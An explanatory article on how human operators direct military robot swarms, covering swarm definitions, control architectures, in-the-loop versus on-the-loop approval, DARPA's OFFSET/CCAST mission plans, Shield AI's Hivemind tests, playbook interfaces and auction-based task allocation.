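# How human operators control military robot swarms

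## What a robot swarm is and where a human can direct it

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another and that people direct as a group. Armed forces want swarms for work in which many cheap machines may do better than one expensive machine, such as searching a large area, guarding a perimeter, acting as decoys or overwhelming an enemy's air defences. They also hope to need fewer people. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, cites an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. With a swarm, one person or a handful would instead direct dozens or hundreds of vehicles.

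Nobody can steer that many vehicles by hand, so the operator (anyone who directs or supervises a swarm during a mission) has to direct something other than the individual machine. In January 2026 the US Department of War opened a competition for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, and in November it announced that the programme had advanced. The software is meant to let a single operator task and manage a fleet of different unmanned vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

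### What makes a group of drones a swarm

A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. At the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang, television viewers saw a recorded flight in which 1,218 drones formed a snowboarder and then the Olympic rings. Peterson (2018), in *PyeongChang*, compares each drone to a pixel. Intel (2018), which built the drones, needed one pilot for the whole fleet. No military programme promises so many machines per person, and Intel could manage it because almost nothing remained to be decided in the air. Animators had drawn the show beforehand, and Intel's algorithms had used a reference image to calculate how many drones were needed, where each should go and the fastest paths, according to Installation International. In flight, the drones exchanged data with a central computer but not with each other.

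Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that this was "true" swarming. Drones that follow pre-set paths appear to act together but do not collaborate, although a drone that dodges its neighbours has at least limited awareness of them. The difference lies in the algorithms, so an onlooker may be unable to see it, and a video of a hundred drones in formation is weak evidence of a swarm.

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said that the drones had no leader or pre-programmed choreography, that each communicated with every other, and that the group adapted when a drone joined or dropped out. This is the developer's own account of a successful demonstration, so it deserves some caution. But it is supported by a detail in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study, which reports that planners had asked for a flight plan for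 each drone and had to get used to the idea that they needed "a box" instead, a volume of air within which the drones would find their own paths.

*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination. By that definition, many machines that attack at once without them are at most a "proto-swarm". A demonstration in Maryland shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg story, an operator for the company Auterion launched five quadcopters, which formed a V. The operator marked five patches of a tank on the image from the lead drone's camera, then lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked to its patch, and struck the tank one after another with chalk instead of explosive. The formation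 flight looks like swarming, but in the attack the operator had already divided up the target and each drone followed only its own patch.

Academic roboticists often require more of a swarm than internal coordination. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes robots that follow local rules based on their own state and surroundings, with no explicit statement of what the group as a whole should do. Many researchers would therefore exclude any group with a central planner. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, think such strictness has held the field back. They knew of no commercial or industrial deployment of a robot swarm, and they argue that a swarm can use centralised components where these help and still be distributed. This looser definition suits military systems better, because their designers mix central and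 local methods freely. It also sets no minimum size. Some of the experts in Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study would accept two robots, while others wanted at least 40.

### Command, control and coordination

Suppose a force sends 60 drones to search twelve city blocks for a mobile radar that can switch off and drive away. The drones may search for the radar and follow it, but a human must approve any attack.

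UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a short companion to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study, divides the direction of such a swarm into three layers. Command is what people order the swarm to do, such as search twelve blocks. Control is how that order reaches the robots and is divided into tasks. The order might go to one lead drone, to several, or to all 60, and something has to determine which drones search which block. Coordination is how the robots carry out the work together. For instance, five drones over the same block have to avoid searching a street twice, and if one turns back with a low battery, the others have to close the gap it leaves.

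These terms can mislead readers who know them from military doctrine, where command and control both mean an officer's authority over other people. In UNIDIR's scheme, the control layer consists largely of algorithms, and the coordination layer consists entirely of exchanges between machines. During a mission, a person acts mostly through command. People shape the two lower layers earlier, when engineers choose the algorithms and commanders accept them, and the operator may be unable to change those choices during the mission.

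Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to keep an operator even when the robots can organise themselves. A person can notice and make up for shortcomings in the software, may have information that the robots lack, and can pass on a change of aim. For example, the operator of the 60 drones might learn by telephone that families are sheltering in one of the twelve blocks, which the swarm's sensors may not have detected.

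### Four ways to organise the swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sets out four models, from most to least centralised: centralised, hierarchical, consensus and emergence. Verbruggen uses the same four. They do not correspond one-to-one with UNIDIR's layers. The first two concern where orders go and the last two concern how robots coordinate with each other, so one swarm can combine models from both pairs.

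Under centralised control, all 60 drones send what they detect to one planner, which sends each drone its own task. Because the planner has all the data, it can quickly find a good or good-enough division of the blocks, and people can work out beforehand roughly what the swarm will do. But this needs a lot of bandwidth, because the planner has to receive reports from 60 drones and send instructions back to each, over a city where buildings and jamming may interrupt the signals both ways. It also needs heavy computation, and losing the planner can cripple the whole swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a partial remedy in which the drone with the lowest tail number, or the one flying highest, takes over when the lead drone fails, but this works only if the successor has the equipment to lead.

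In hierarchical control, some drones act as squad leaders and direct the others. Twelve leaders, one for each block, might each direct four other drones. Losing a leader then disrupts only one block, and a leader close to its squad can respond to events without waiting for a distant planner. Less data also has to travel to a single point. However, orders take time to pass down through the levels, and the delay increases as the group grows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report, based on a single interview, that hierarchical control works particularly well in small groups.

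In coordination by consensus, the drones have no leader. They exchange messages and divide the work by voting or by bidding for tasks in an auction. Low-bandwidth links are enough, and the process continues if any one drone is lost. But agreement can take several rounds, and each drone contributes only information about its own surroundings. Two drones at opposite ends of the search area may both make sensible bids and still leave the group with a worse plan than a central planner would have found. The operator can predict that the drones will divide up the blocks, but less easily how.

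Emergent coordination can work without direct messages. Each drone reacts to what it observes its neighbours doing, as starlings do in a flock, or to changes that other drones have made in the environment, as termites do when they build mounds. The resulting group pattern is called emergent behaviour because it arises from the robots' interactions and is not described in any robot's program. The rules can be simple, as in a model of animal groups that Kolling and colleagues summarise. Each animal has three zones around it. It moves away from neighbours in the zone of repulsion, lines up with those in the zone of orientation and moves towards those in the zone of attraction. These rules produce a loose cluster, a rotating ring or either of two kinds of parallel movement, depending only on the sizes of the zones and the starting conditions.

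Such a swarm appeals to militaries because its robots send no messages for an enemy to jam, and it can lose robots without losing a leader. Its weakness is unpredictability. Although engineers know the rules each robot follows, they can predict what 60 robots will do together only in limited circumstances.

Speed is harder to assign to one model, because people use the word for different things. A central planner tends to find a good plan sooner. Ant colonies find the shortest route to food without a planner, as Scharre points out, but they need many repetitions. Decentralised models tend to react sooner, since a drone that detects the radar can follow it without waiting for instructions. Speed can also mean how soon the swarm responds to an operator's order. For this, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli favour broadcasting the order to the whole group over passing it through leaders, partly because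 a swarm that works out the details for itself needs fewer orders.

All of this is informed judgement rather than measurement. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli drew on published work, 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists, and they present their rankings of the architectures as relative. Scharre argues partly by analogy with insects and with the Allied paratroopers who were scattered across Normandy in small groups that the Germans found nearly impossible to counter. The paratroopers are a doubtful guide to robots because they knew the purpose of the invasion and could improvise towards it when they could no longer follow their plan, whereas a simple drone can only follow its rules.

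The right balance depends on the job. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that resilience and speed may matter most in a mass attack on air defences, and that predictability may matter more than speed when a swarm attacks soft targets. The search for the radar involves both kinds of work. While the drones are only looking, an odd choice of route wastes a few minutes. When an attack is likely to follow in a populated city, unexpected behaviour can do much more harm.

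### What the operator can decide

The architecture determines how an order reaches the drones, but commanders can still choose what the order contains. Scharre lists several forms of human control. In one, commanders develop a detailed plan, launch the swarm and let it adapt the plan to events. For the radar search, they might fix which drones enter from which side, which blocks they search first and what they do on finding the radar, but leave the exact flight paths to the machines. In another, commanders set only higher-level tasks, such as "find enemy targets", and the swarm works out which drones go where.

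A less obvious method is to change the swarm's goals or the preferences of its robots. If the operator sets the 60 drones to prioritise staying hidden over covering ground quickly, their routes may change all over the city without any order about routes. The result is harder to foresee than that of a plan, because the operator specifies what counts as a good action but leaves the choice of actions to the swarm.

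In Scharre's remaining form of control, several controllers share work that is too much for one person. They can split the swarm, with one person directing the drones over six blocks and a colleague directing the rest. They can also split the job by function, with one controller monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting goals and another approving high-risk actions such as the use of force. Controllers can share the work whether they direct the swarm through plans, tasks or preferences.

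A commander can combine all of these in one mission. Scharre borrows a model from researchers who built software agents for real-time strategy games. Squad-level agents handled tactics, operational-level agents moved the squads, and strategy-level agents made decisions such as when to attack. In principle, a human or a machine could fill each level, and each level could coordinate in its own way. The 60 drones might follow a detailed plan on the way to the city and then receive a single task, to search the twelve blocks. If the radar switched off, the operator could raise the value assigned to staying hidden and wait for it to transmit again, while a second controller decided whether to attack. Scharre, writing in 2015, described what a person might direct but reported no trials, so his list doesn't show how well each method works.

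### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop if the machine acts only after a person approves, and on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. In *What are the implications of new and emerging technologies, including AI*, an interview from Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, an expert instead says that the person in the loop makes the go or no-go decision, while the person on the loop is "merely observing". This description of being on the loop leaves out the power to stop the machine, which matters because someone without the means or time to halt an attack can only watch it.

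An operator can be in the loop for one action and on the loop for another during the same flight. In the search of the twelve blocks, the operator is on the loop, because the drones choose their streets and carry on unless told otherwise. For an attack on the radar, the operator is in the loop. When the Department of Defense announced the Perdix test, the official in charge stressed that humans would always be in the loop of the future battle network, but also praised the drones for making decisions collectively. Those statements are compatible only if they refer to different decisions.

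The terms also do not necessarily describe what the hardware can do. Some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). A change of orders could move the operator of such a weapon from in the loop to on the loop without any change to the machine. US policy defines autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The policy, as worded by the Department of Defense in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not specify whether the operator must be in the loop or on the loop, and the legal debate is largely about what such judgement has to involve. In June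 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Even a firm rule that a person must approve any attack does not settle what one approval covers. For example, the operator in Maryland sent five drones at the tank with one press of a button.

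## Detailed plans prepared before launch

A mission plan lists the tasks a swarm will carry out, their order and the conditions for starting each one. People exercise most of their command by writing this plan before launch. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli count such pre-programmed behaviour as a form of command, alongside the orders an operator gives.

The plan is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box, or node, holds one or more tasks. Each arrow is a dependency: the task it points to cannot start until the task it comes from has finished. For example, an arrow runs from searching for a radar to photographing it, because a drone cannot photograph a radar that nobody has found. Other tasks start at launch or wait for a signal, which is a go-ahead, usually from a person. Planners put a signal wherever they want somebody to look at the situation before the next phase starts.

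A detailed public record of such plans comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run from 2017 to 2021 by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. OFFSET aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more air and ground robots in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET “Sprinters” Encouraged to Share Innovative Ideas for Swarm Systems* (2017). Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system. Raytheon BBN's team, called CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), included Oregon State University and the company SIFT.

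The teams practised in mock towns that the US military uses for urban training. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. CCAST brought 139 drones and 44 ground robots, all cheap commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each. In the scenario, an opposing force held the town and guarded high-value targets there. Printed markers stood in for enemies, bombs and clues. Some markers could "neutralise" a robot over Bluetooth, disabling it until a medic revived it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists the four phases of the official mission: deployment and reconnaissance, isolating the main objectives, raiding the town, and seizing key terrain.

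### CCAST's plan tree

CCAST's own plans typically had three phases. The swarm first gathered intelligence, then used it to locate a high-value target, and finally secured the target. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives the fullest description and also measures the workload of CCAST's operators. It is a developers' account, since all three authors worked on the team, but it is candid about what went wrong.

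The planners started from a library of plays, which are named group manoeuvres that CCAST called tactics. The play they used most in the first phase was the building survey, in which four drones with forward-facing cameras inspect the sides of a building and a fifth with a downward-facing camera inspects the roof. A node in the plan could contain one or more surveys.

The planners also had to keep the drones out of each other's way. The drones were all less than 40 centimetres across, but their GPS positions could be wrong by up to five metres. The planners therefore divided the town into regions and gave each region its own signal, so that the operator could send drones into one part of the town at a time. Ideally, the regions were shaped like slices of a pie centred on the launch zone, so that drones bound for different regions didn't cross paths.

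Before an exercise, the team could rehearse a plan in a simulator. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) used the simulator to study how often drones blocked one another. The study assigned 60 virtual drones to survey twelve buildings in a mock town in Washington state, and varied the spacing between drones on the ground and the number of waves in which they took off. The waves launched 90 seconds apart, with the first going to the farthest building in each region and later waves to progressively closer ones.

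In 800 simulated missions, the best number of waves depended on the set of buildings. With one set of twelve, two waves gave the shortest total delay and every further wave increased it. With another set, spread over the same town in much the same way, the delay fell up to three waves and then levelled off. A planner could hardly have predicted this difference from a map, which is a good reason to rehearse missions in simulation.

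Brown and Adams also checked the simulator against a real shift at Fort Campbell by running that day's plan through it 20 times. The simulated and real counts of new blockages per minute had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. That is a strong result, although it rests on a single shift. The main mismatch was at one heavily fortified building, where the simulator produced many blockages and the real swarm had none. Hostile markers there had neutralised the real drones, and the simulator could not predict these losses because it did not include an enemy.

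On the day of the mission, the software assigned real vehicles to the roles in the plan only after the crew had set them out in the launch zone and switched them on. For a role such as "drone with a forward-facing camera", the software chose the suitable vehicle nearest to the relevant building. If a drone failed to start, the plan could still go ahead as long as the crew had brought another with the same equipment.

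The operator, whom CCAST called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the plan as a tree floating above a model of the town. Each signal appeared as a red button with a raised cover. When the operator pointed at a node, the display highlighted the vehicles and places involved, so the operator could make a last check before pressing the button. In one shift with simulated vehicles, the operator sent the first group to the west side of the town at 13:00, the second to the east side at 13:01 and the third to the centre within the same minute.

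### A plan for the radar search

The 60 drones that have to find a mobile radar in twelve city blocks could follow a similar plan. The planners could assign five drones to each block, group the blocks into four regions of three, and send the drones out in three waves of 20.

| Task | Drones | Starting condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey the farthest block in each region | 20 | The operator's first signal |
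| 2. Survey the middle block in each region | 20 | 90 seconds after task 1 starts |
| 3. Survey the nearest block in each region | 20 | 90 seconds after task 2 starts |
| 4. Photograph a suspected radar from every side | 5 | A drone reports a possible radar, and the operator sends a second signal |
| 5. Follow the radar and keep it in view | 5, with replacements | The operator confirms from the photographs that it is the radar |
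| 6. Attack the radar | 2 | A person approves the attack |

The drones would still make some decisions themselves. If they worked like CCAST's, each would plan its own route on board, using a partly random method so that neighbouring drones would tend to find different routes to the same block. A drone with no clear path would hover and restart its route planning every ten seconds until it found a path or its battery ran low. During task 5, a drone running out of power would call for a replacement and stay with the radar until the replacement arrived. But no drone could decide for itself to skip a block, search a thirteenth or begin task 4.

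Writing the plan out this way also reveals a weakness. CCAST's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so if all 60 search at once, the swarm may find the radar when too few drones have enough charge left to follow it. The planners could hold ten back, but then two blocks would have to wait. They can debate this the day before launch. The officer responsible for the airspace and the legal adviser can also read the same six lines and object to any of them, which they could not do if the operator made up orders during the flight.

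### What planners cannot write down

Suppose a mission has five phases, each of which can end in success, partial success or failure. The mission can then unfold in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, ways. To tailor each phase to the outcomes of all earlier phases, planners would need one version of the first phase, three of the second, nine of the third, 27 of the fourth and 81 of the fifth, or 121 in total.

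Planners can greatly reduce the work by basing the plan for each phase only on how the previous phase ended. They then need 13 versions, one for the first phase and three for each of the other four. But they can't tailor the plan for the fifth phase to earlier events, such as the loss of half the swarm in the second. Three outcomes per phase is also already a crude description. "Partial success" would have to cover both a radar that one drone briefly detected and then lost and a pair of radars of which one is a decoy.

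CCAST's operators generally ran the plan as it stood and dealt with anything new by ordering further plays themselves, so the plan did not need a branch for every contingency. This left the operator with a lot to do on the shift of 16 November 2021, when visitors came to watch. The operator launched the first phase at 10:00. The drones soon got in each other's way, and the operator spent much of the next 15 minutes changing the altitude of some and stopping others to give them new tasks. By 10:15 most of the drones had come back because they had finished, had run low on power or had met a hostile marker. One crew member walked through the launch zone with a device that revived the neutralised drones, others changed the batteries, and the operator sent the drones out again manually. The second phase did not start until just before 10:54.

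For about 50 minutes, then, the prepared plan was of little use beyond its opening move. This may overstate the weakness of planning, since the scenario had unusually many hostile markers and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible for its visitors. But a real enemy would probably disrupt a plan at least as much.

One of the two operators told Adams and colleagues that running a plan was fairly light work, but that there was "no real mechanism" for amending it as new threats appeared. The same operator described the anxiety of the first minutes, when "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". Plans reduce the operator's work but also create this risk, because one press of a button can commit a large part of the swarm.

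Something similar happened the following day, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. The team had never flown in such wind and had first sent up two drones as a test. The operator started the mission plan at 13:31, and drones of one older model began to fall almost immediately, most probably because the wind had tilted them beyond their limits. The display was not receiving the drones' positions, so the operator could not order them back until the team fixed it. The recall began at 13:37. The same problems could have occurred with orders given by hand, but an operator who sends out a few drones at a time puts fewer at risk before noticing a problem.

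### Changing the plan in flight

Replanning means changing the plan during a mission, and the changes range from small to large. If a crane blocks a street, one drone needs a new route. If a drone crashes, another has to take over its side of the block. If the radar drives out of the twelve blocks, someone has to decide whether to break off the search and chase it. CCAST's vehicles found their own new routes, and its software could pass a task from a drone with a low battery to a fresh one, but the operator remained responsible for changes to the mission.

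In another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), the vehicles also helped with that job by proposing actions, which a human supervisor approved or rejected. In the radar search, the drones might propose that five of them leave block nine to follow a lorry heading north. The operator no longer has to notice the lorry, choose the drones and write the order, but is still in the loop because the drones need approval before they act.

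The operator has to judge the drones' proposal largely on what they have reported, and rejecting it does not produce a better one. Jamming may also cut the link before the operator can answer. Drones that must wait for an answer may lose the lorry. If they are allowed to go ahead after a set time, the operator has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and cannot stop them without a link. Planners therefore have to choose before launch whether the drones will wait or go ahead, even when the system can replan in flight.

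### What Shield AI tested in Oklahoma

In a test reported in June 2026, the US company Shield AI used its Hivemind software to pilot its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, together with several Hornets, fast drones from the European company Destinus. According to MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026), the aircraft received their mission plans before launch, and Hivemind then had to adapt the flight paths and coordinate the aircraft again when updates arrived during the flight. The V-BAT relayed messages between the ground station and the Hornets.

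Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* adds the general remark that a drone able to take new objectives in flight and redistribute tasks across its team "without human intervention" is a different category of asset. InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling under a headline about why the operator is no longer needed, presents this as a result of the test, reporting that Hivemind redistributed targets among the drones in the air with no human involved.

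Shield AI claims less in *Powered by Hivemind*, an undated case study. The study does not mention Oklahoma, but the second phase it describes is very probably the same test, because the aircraft, relay and in-flight updates are the same. In that phase, a Hornet received a new target location from the V-BAT and planned a low-altitude route to it, allowing for threats that appeared on the way, without anyone editing its waypoints. Hivemind also coordinated the timing of several Hornets so that they could approach from different directions. An operator had defined the targets and kept the decision to engage.

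The company reports new routes and coordinated timing, but it does not report that the software automatically reassigned a task from one aircraft to another. A simple test would be to remove one Hornet from the mission in mid-flight and see whether the others cover its target without a new order. The case study also doesn't give the number of Hornets, the number of attempts or any failures, so readers cannot tell whether the system works reliably or succeeded only once.

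MilitaryLeak also repeats the claim that collaborative drone operations "are ready to deploy today", which looks like advertising. Nine days later, in a press release about a further test in Spain, Shield AI (2026) said its next evaluation would focus on repeatability, reliability and integration with operators' existing command systems, all of which a force would want to check before deployment.

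Even if the software proves reliable, replanning loses some of the benefit of reviewing a plan before launch, because reviewers who approved the original route have not approved the one the software draws during the flight. They can still review the limits that any new route must respect, and there is some evidence that software can stay within such limits. Shield AI (2026) reports that in an earlier test with a Hornet, Hivemind steered around closed areas even when their boundaries changed during the flight. But somebody has to enter the limits. If the planners drew the original route to avoid a hospital but nobody marked the hospital as a closed area, the new route may go straight over it.

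## High-level tasks and pre-arranged manoeuvres

When CCAST's operators ordered plays outside the mission plan, they chose a task and a place, and software worked out which drones would go and how they would get there. This delegation by task commits the operator to much less in advance than a plan does, but the operator can order only what engineers have prepared the swarm to do.

### From simple commands to broad intent

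Orders to a swarm differ in how much they leave to the machines. In one simple command that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, an operator tells a swarm to go to area B, look for red things and form a protective boundary around any it finds. By 2020 swarms could follow such commands in tests and simulations, but engineers first had to define "red thing" and "protective boundary" in code. For the radar search, they would have to define what a radar looks like to a drone's sensors, and how much of a block a drone must see before the block counts as searched.

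An operator can also choose a behaviour from a library that every robot carries, for example by switching all 60 drones in a swarm from searching to following. The order is very short, but the operator has to know what each behaviour looks like when 60 drones perform it together, and has to make the switch at the right time.

Orders that state only a broad intent leave the most decisions to the robots. In a firefighting example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the commander orders the swarm to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and create a path for fire engines, and the robots work out among themselves what each task involves. In 2020, researchers were still exploring such orders, and nobody had validated a scalable, flexible and adaptive method of directing swarms.

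The operator calls a play by name and then adds as much detail as the situation requires. This combines some of the brevity of a stored behaviour with some of the precision of a detailed command.

### Calling a play

The idea comes from team sports. In *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), Miller, Funk and colleagues began with the problem of too few operators. The unmanned aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each, while a DARPA programme aimed for one person to control five or more combat drones. A quarterback or team captain similarly directs several teammates during a game, by calling a play by name. The players know the play's goal and what each of them may do, so they can adapt to their opponents without further orders.

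Both teams that built complete systems for OFFSET drew on this idea. Miller worked at SIFT, the company that later helped build CCAST. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* credits playbooks as an inspiration for Northrop Grumman's system.

To respond to a play as a teammate would, software must work from the same definition of the play as the operator. Miller and colleagues provide this definition as a tree of tasks that the operator and the planning software both use. In their example, a ground attack must include a flight to the target, an attack and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences with artillery, a decoy or a second attack. The operator can choose one of these methods or leave the choice to the software.

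Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes how an operator uses a play called "Airfield Denial". The operator selects it from three mission types and marks four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan", and the planner chooses the aircraft and fills in the remaining steps. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the planner, can choose particular aircraft, set waypoints or require the aircraft to fly in formation. If these demands conflict, for instance because the aircraft lack the fuel to reach the target, the planner reports that it cannot produce a plan.

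Miller and colleagues note that an operator can quickly order a drone to "reconnoitre" an area, but this authorises it to take any path at any speed. An operator who cares about the path has to take the time to specify it. Beyond a certain point, though, more detail is useless. Their example is an order to set the wing flaps to 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16, which nobody can usefully give in advance because the right setting becomes clear only a fraction of a second before the aircraft needs it. They also reserve some choices, including the choice of target, for people even where software could make them.

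Miller also separates goals from plans. Software that receives a goal may use any means to achieve it, whereas software that receives a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. In either case, the software must report if it cannot comply. "Survey block nine" is a plan, so the drones should finish photographing the buildings even if the radar drives away halfway through. "Find the radar" is a goal, and might require them to abandon block nine and follow the radar. The operator can also require or forbid specific actions, or use preference weights to set priorities among outcomes.

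The prototype accepted plans and required actions, but not yet the goals and prohibitions that the theory included. The operator could therefore make an aircraft fly through a certain valley but could not simply forbid it to do so. Miller expected prohibitions to be fairly easy to add.

### A building survey, from menu to vehicles

CCAST's building survey is an example of a play used with real drones. According to Adams and colleagues, the operator could order it in three ways. The quickest was to point a hand controller at a building in the virtual town, open a menu next to it and order an immediate survey, leaving every other choice to the software. The operator could also use that menu to open an order form with the building already filled in, then adjust the details before confirming. Or the operator could start from the main menu and choose both the play and the vehicles, which gave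 the most control but took longer. Before each exercise, the team trimmed the list of plays to those it expected to need.

The order went to the dispatcher, a central program that turned plays into instructions for individual vehicles. The operator could specify the survey's five drones at three levels of detail:

- *Named vehicles.* The operator gave the call sign of each drone. This is useful when the operator knows something that the dispatcher does not, for example that one drone's camera has been giving blurred pictures.
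- *A labelled group.* Any vehicle that carried the label accepted the task. In the radar search, the operator might label the drones over the northern blocks as a sub-swarm and give the next task to that label.
- *Any suitable vehicle.* The operator left the field on "wildcard", and the dispatcher took the nearest drones that had the right cameras and no other task. Only the position of the camera mattered, so one survey could combine several models of drone.

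The dispatcher also used a three-dimensional model of the town to choose viewing points that the drones should be able to reach. The drones did the rest themselves. According to Brown and Adams, each drone climbed to a random altitude between 25 and 50 metres and planned its route on the way up. It flew above the rooftops and trees to the building, then descended, often to about five metres above the ground, to look for markers on the walls. It then returned to its take-off point. The operator had sent five drones to inspect a building with one order, without choosing a drone, a route or an altitude.

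If the survey could not go ahead, CCAST announced "Surveil failed" in a synthetic voice. This fit Miller's view that a subordinate should report failure, but the operator could not tell from the message whether another drone was in the way or the viewing point was out of reach. A drone behind a building could also lose its link to the base station and be unable to report, so an operator who heard nothing could not be sure that the survey was going well.

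Choosing the nearest suitable drones is sensible for a single survey, but it can work badly for two in quick succession, because the first may use drones that the second needs much more. Avoiding this requires a method that compares tasks as well as drones.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

Task allocation is the procedure for deciding which robot does which task. In many experimental swarms, the robots hold an auction in which each robot bids its estimate of the resources a task would take. For example, if two drones have to inspect buildings X and Y, each might bid the number of minutes it would need to reach each building.

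| | Building X | Building Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drone 2 | 3 | 9 |

A simple auction accepts the lowest bid first, so drone 1 goes to X, which takes 2 minutes. Drone 2 then has to go to Y, which takes 9, for a total of 11 minutes. If drone 1 went to Y and drone 2 to X, each would fly for 3 minutes, for a total of only 6. Since the drones fly at the same time, they would also reach both buildings within 3 minutes instead of 9. The auction misses this better assignment because it picks the lowest bid without comparing how much time drone 1 would save at each building. Drone 1 is closer to both, but it would reach X only one minute sooner than drone 2 would, and Y six minutes sooner.

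Two drones can be matched to two buildings in only two ways, which are easy to check, but twelve drones can be matched to twelve buildings in about 479 million ways. A central planner can still quickly find the assignment with the lowest total bid by using the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for matching tasks to workers one to one, but it must first collect every drone's bids. The problem becomes much harder when each drone has to visit several buildings, because its bid for each building then depends on where it has just been.

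Consensus auctions remove the need for a central auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) developed a widely used family of them in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Each drone keeps its own list of the best bid it knows of for every task and which drone made it. In the example, both drones begin by claiming X, the building for which each has the lower bid. They then exchange lists. Drone 2 learns that drone 1 has bid 2 for X, so it gives up X and claims Y with a bid of 9. After another exchange, their lists match and the auction ends.

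The drones have agreed on who does what, but their plan still takes 11 minutes and is not the best one. Choi and colleagues prove only that, under reasonable assumptions about how robots score tasks, the robots will reach an assignment without conflicts and that there is a limit to how poor it can be.

In a more elaborate version, each drone bids for a bundle of tasks. It adds tasks one at a time, fitting each into its route where it brings the most benefit. If another drone outbids it for one task, it must give up that task and every task it added afterwards. For example, a drone that has claimed block three may make a good bid for block four because it will already be next door. If it loses block three, it will have to fly to block four from farther away, so its old bid is wrong.

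### What lost messages do to an auction

Suppose that drone 1's bid for X never reaches drone 2. Each drone records itself as the winner of X, so both fly there and neither goes to Y. Such mistakes can also happen when one robot acts as auctioneer, an arrangement that Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge (2020) studied in *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*. If the winner of a task receives the award but its acknowledgement gets lost, the auctioneer treats the task as unassigned and goes to do it as well.

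They compared six types of auction, in simulation and on real quadcopters. Many performed about equally well with perfect links but deteriorated in different ways as the links got worse, so a force cannot use trials with good communications to choose between them. One easy improvement was for the auctioneer to repeat the results of earlier rounds during later ones.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) measured how often such methods fail. In one experiment, four simulated robots had up to 500 rounds of messages to divide ten targets among themselves before moving. One method was a version of the bundle auction designed for robots that do not act in step. With perfect links, it assigned every target to exactly one robot in all 100 trials, and the assignment then held steady in 98. With half the messages lost, it produced a complete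 assignment in 35 trials and a steady one in nine.

Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even then. In one, every robot applies the Hungarian method to the same data, so they all reach the same answer without exchanging bids. The test suited this method unusually well because each robot knew all the targets and starting positions from the beginning. Once moving, robots using this method still depended on messages to learn which targets their teammates had already visited, and under poor communications they made an average of 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission.

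Robots that cannot agree on task assignments beforehand may still do the job reasonably well, because they can keep reallocating tasks as they move. In Lott and Honary's moving trials, the busiest robot travelled an average of 26.9 steps under poor communications with the bundle auction, against 24.5 with the best method. The trials used four robots on an empty grid, so the gap could be much wider for 60 drones among buildings. Still, the result suggests that lost messages in a search mainly waste time and battery power. The effects could be worse in an attack, where the same fault might send two armed drones to one vehicle and none to another.

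### What a bid leaves out

Even a perfect auction minimises only the quantity its designers chose to measure. Lott and Honary measured both the total distance travelled by all robots and the length of the longest single route, which roughly determines when the job is finished. With perfect links, the shared Hungarian calculation typically gave a longest route of 22.5 steps and a total of 70. The other method that withstood message loss gave a longest route of 40 and a total of 51.5. In the radar search, shorter individual routes would mean finding the radar sooner, while a shorter total would leave the swarm with more charge for following it. The commander might well have a preference, but the engineers have usually already made the choice when writing the formula for the bids.

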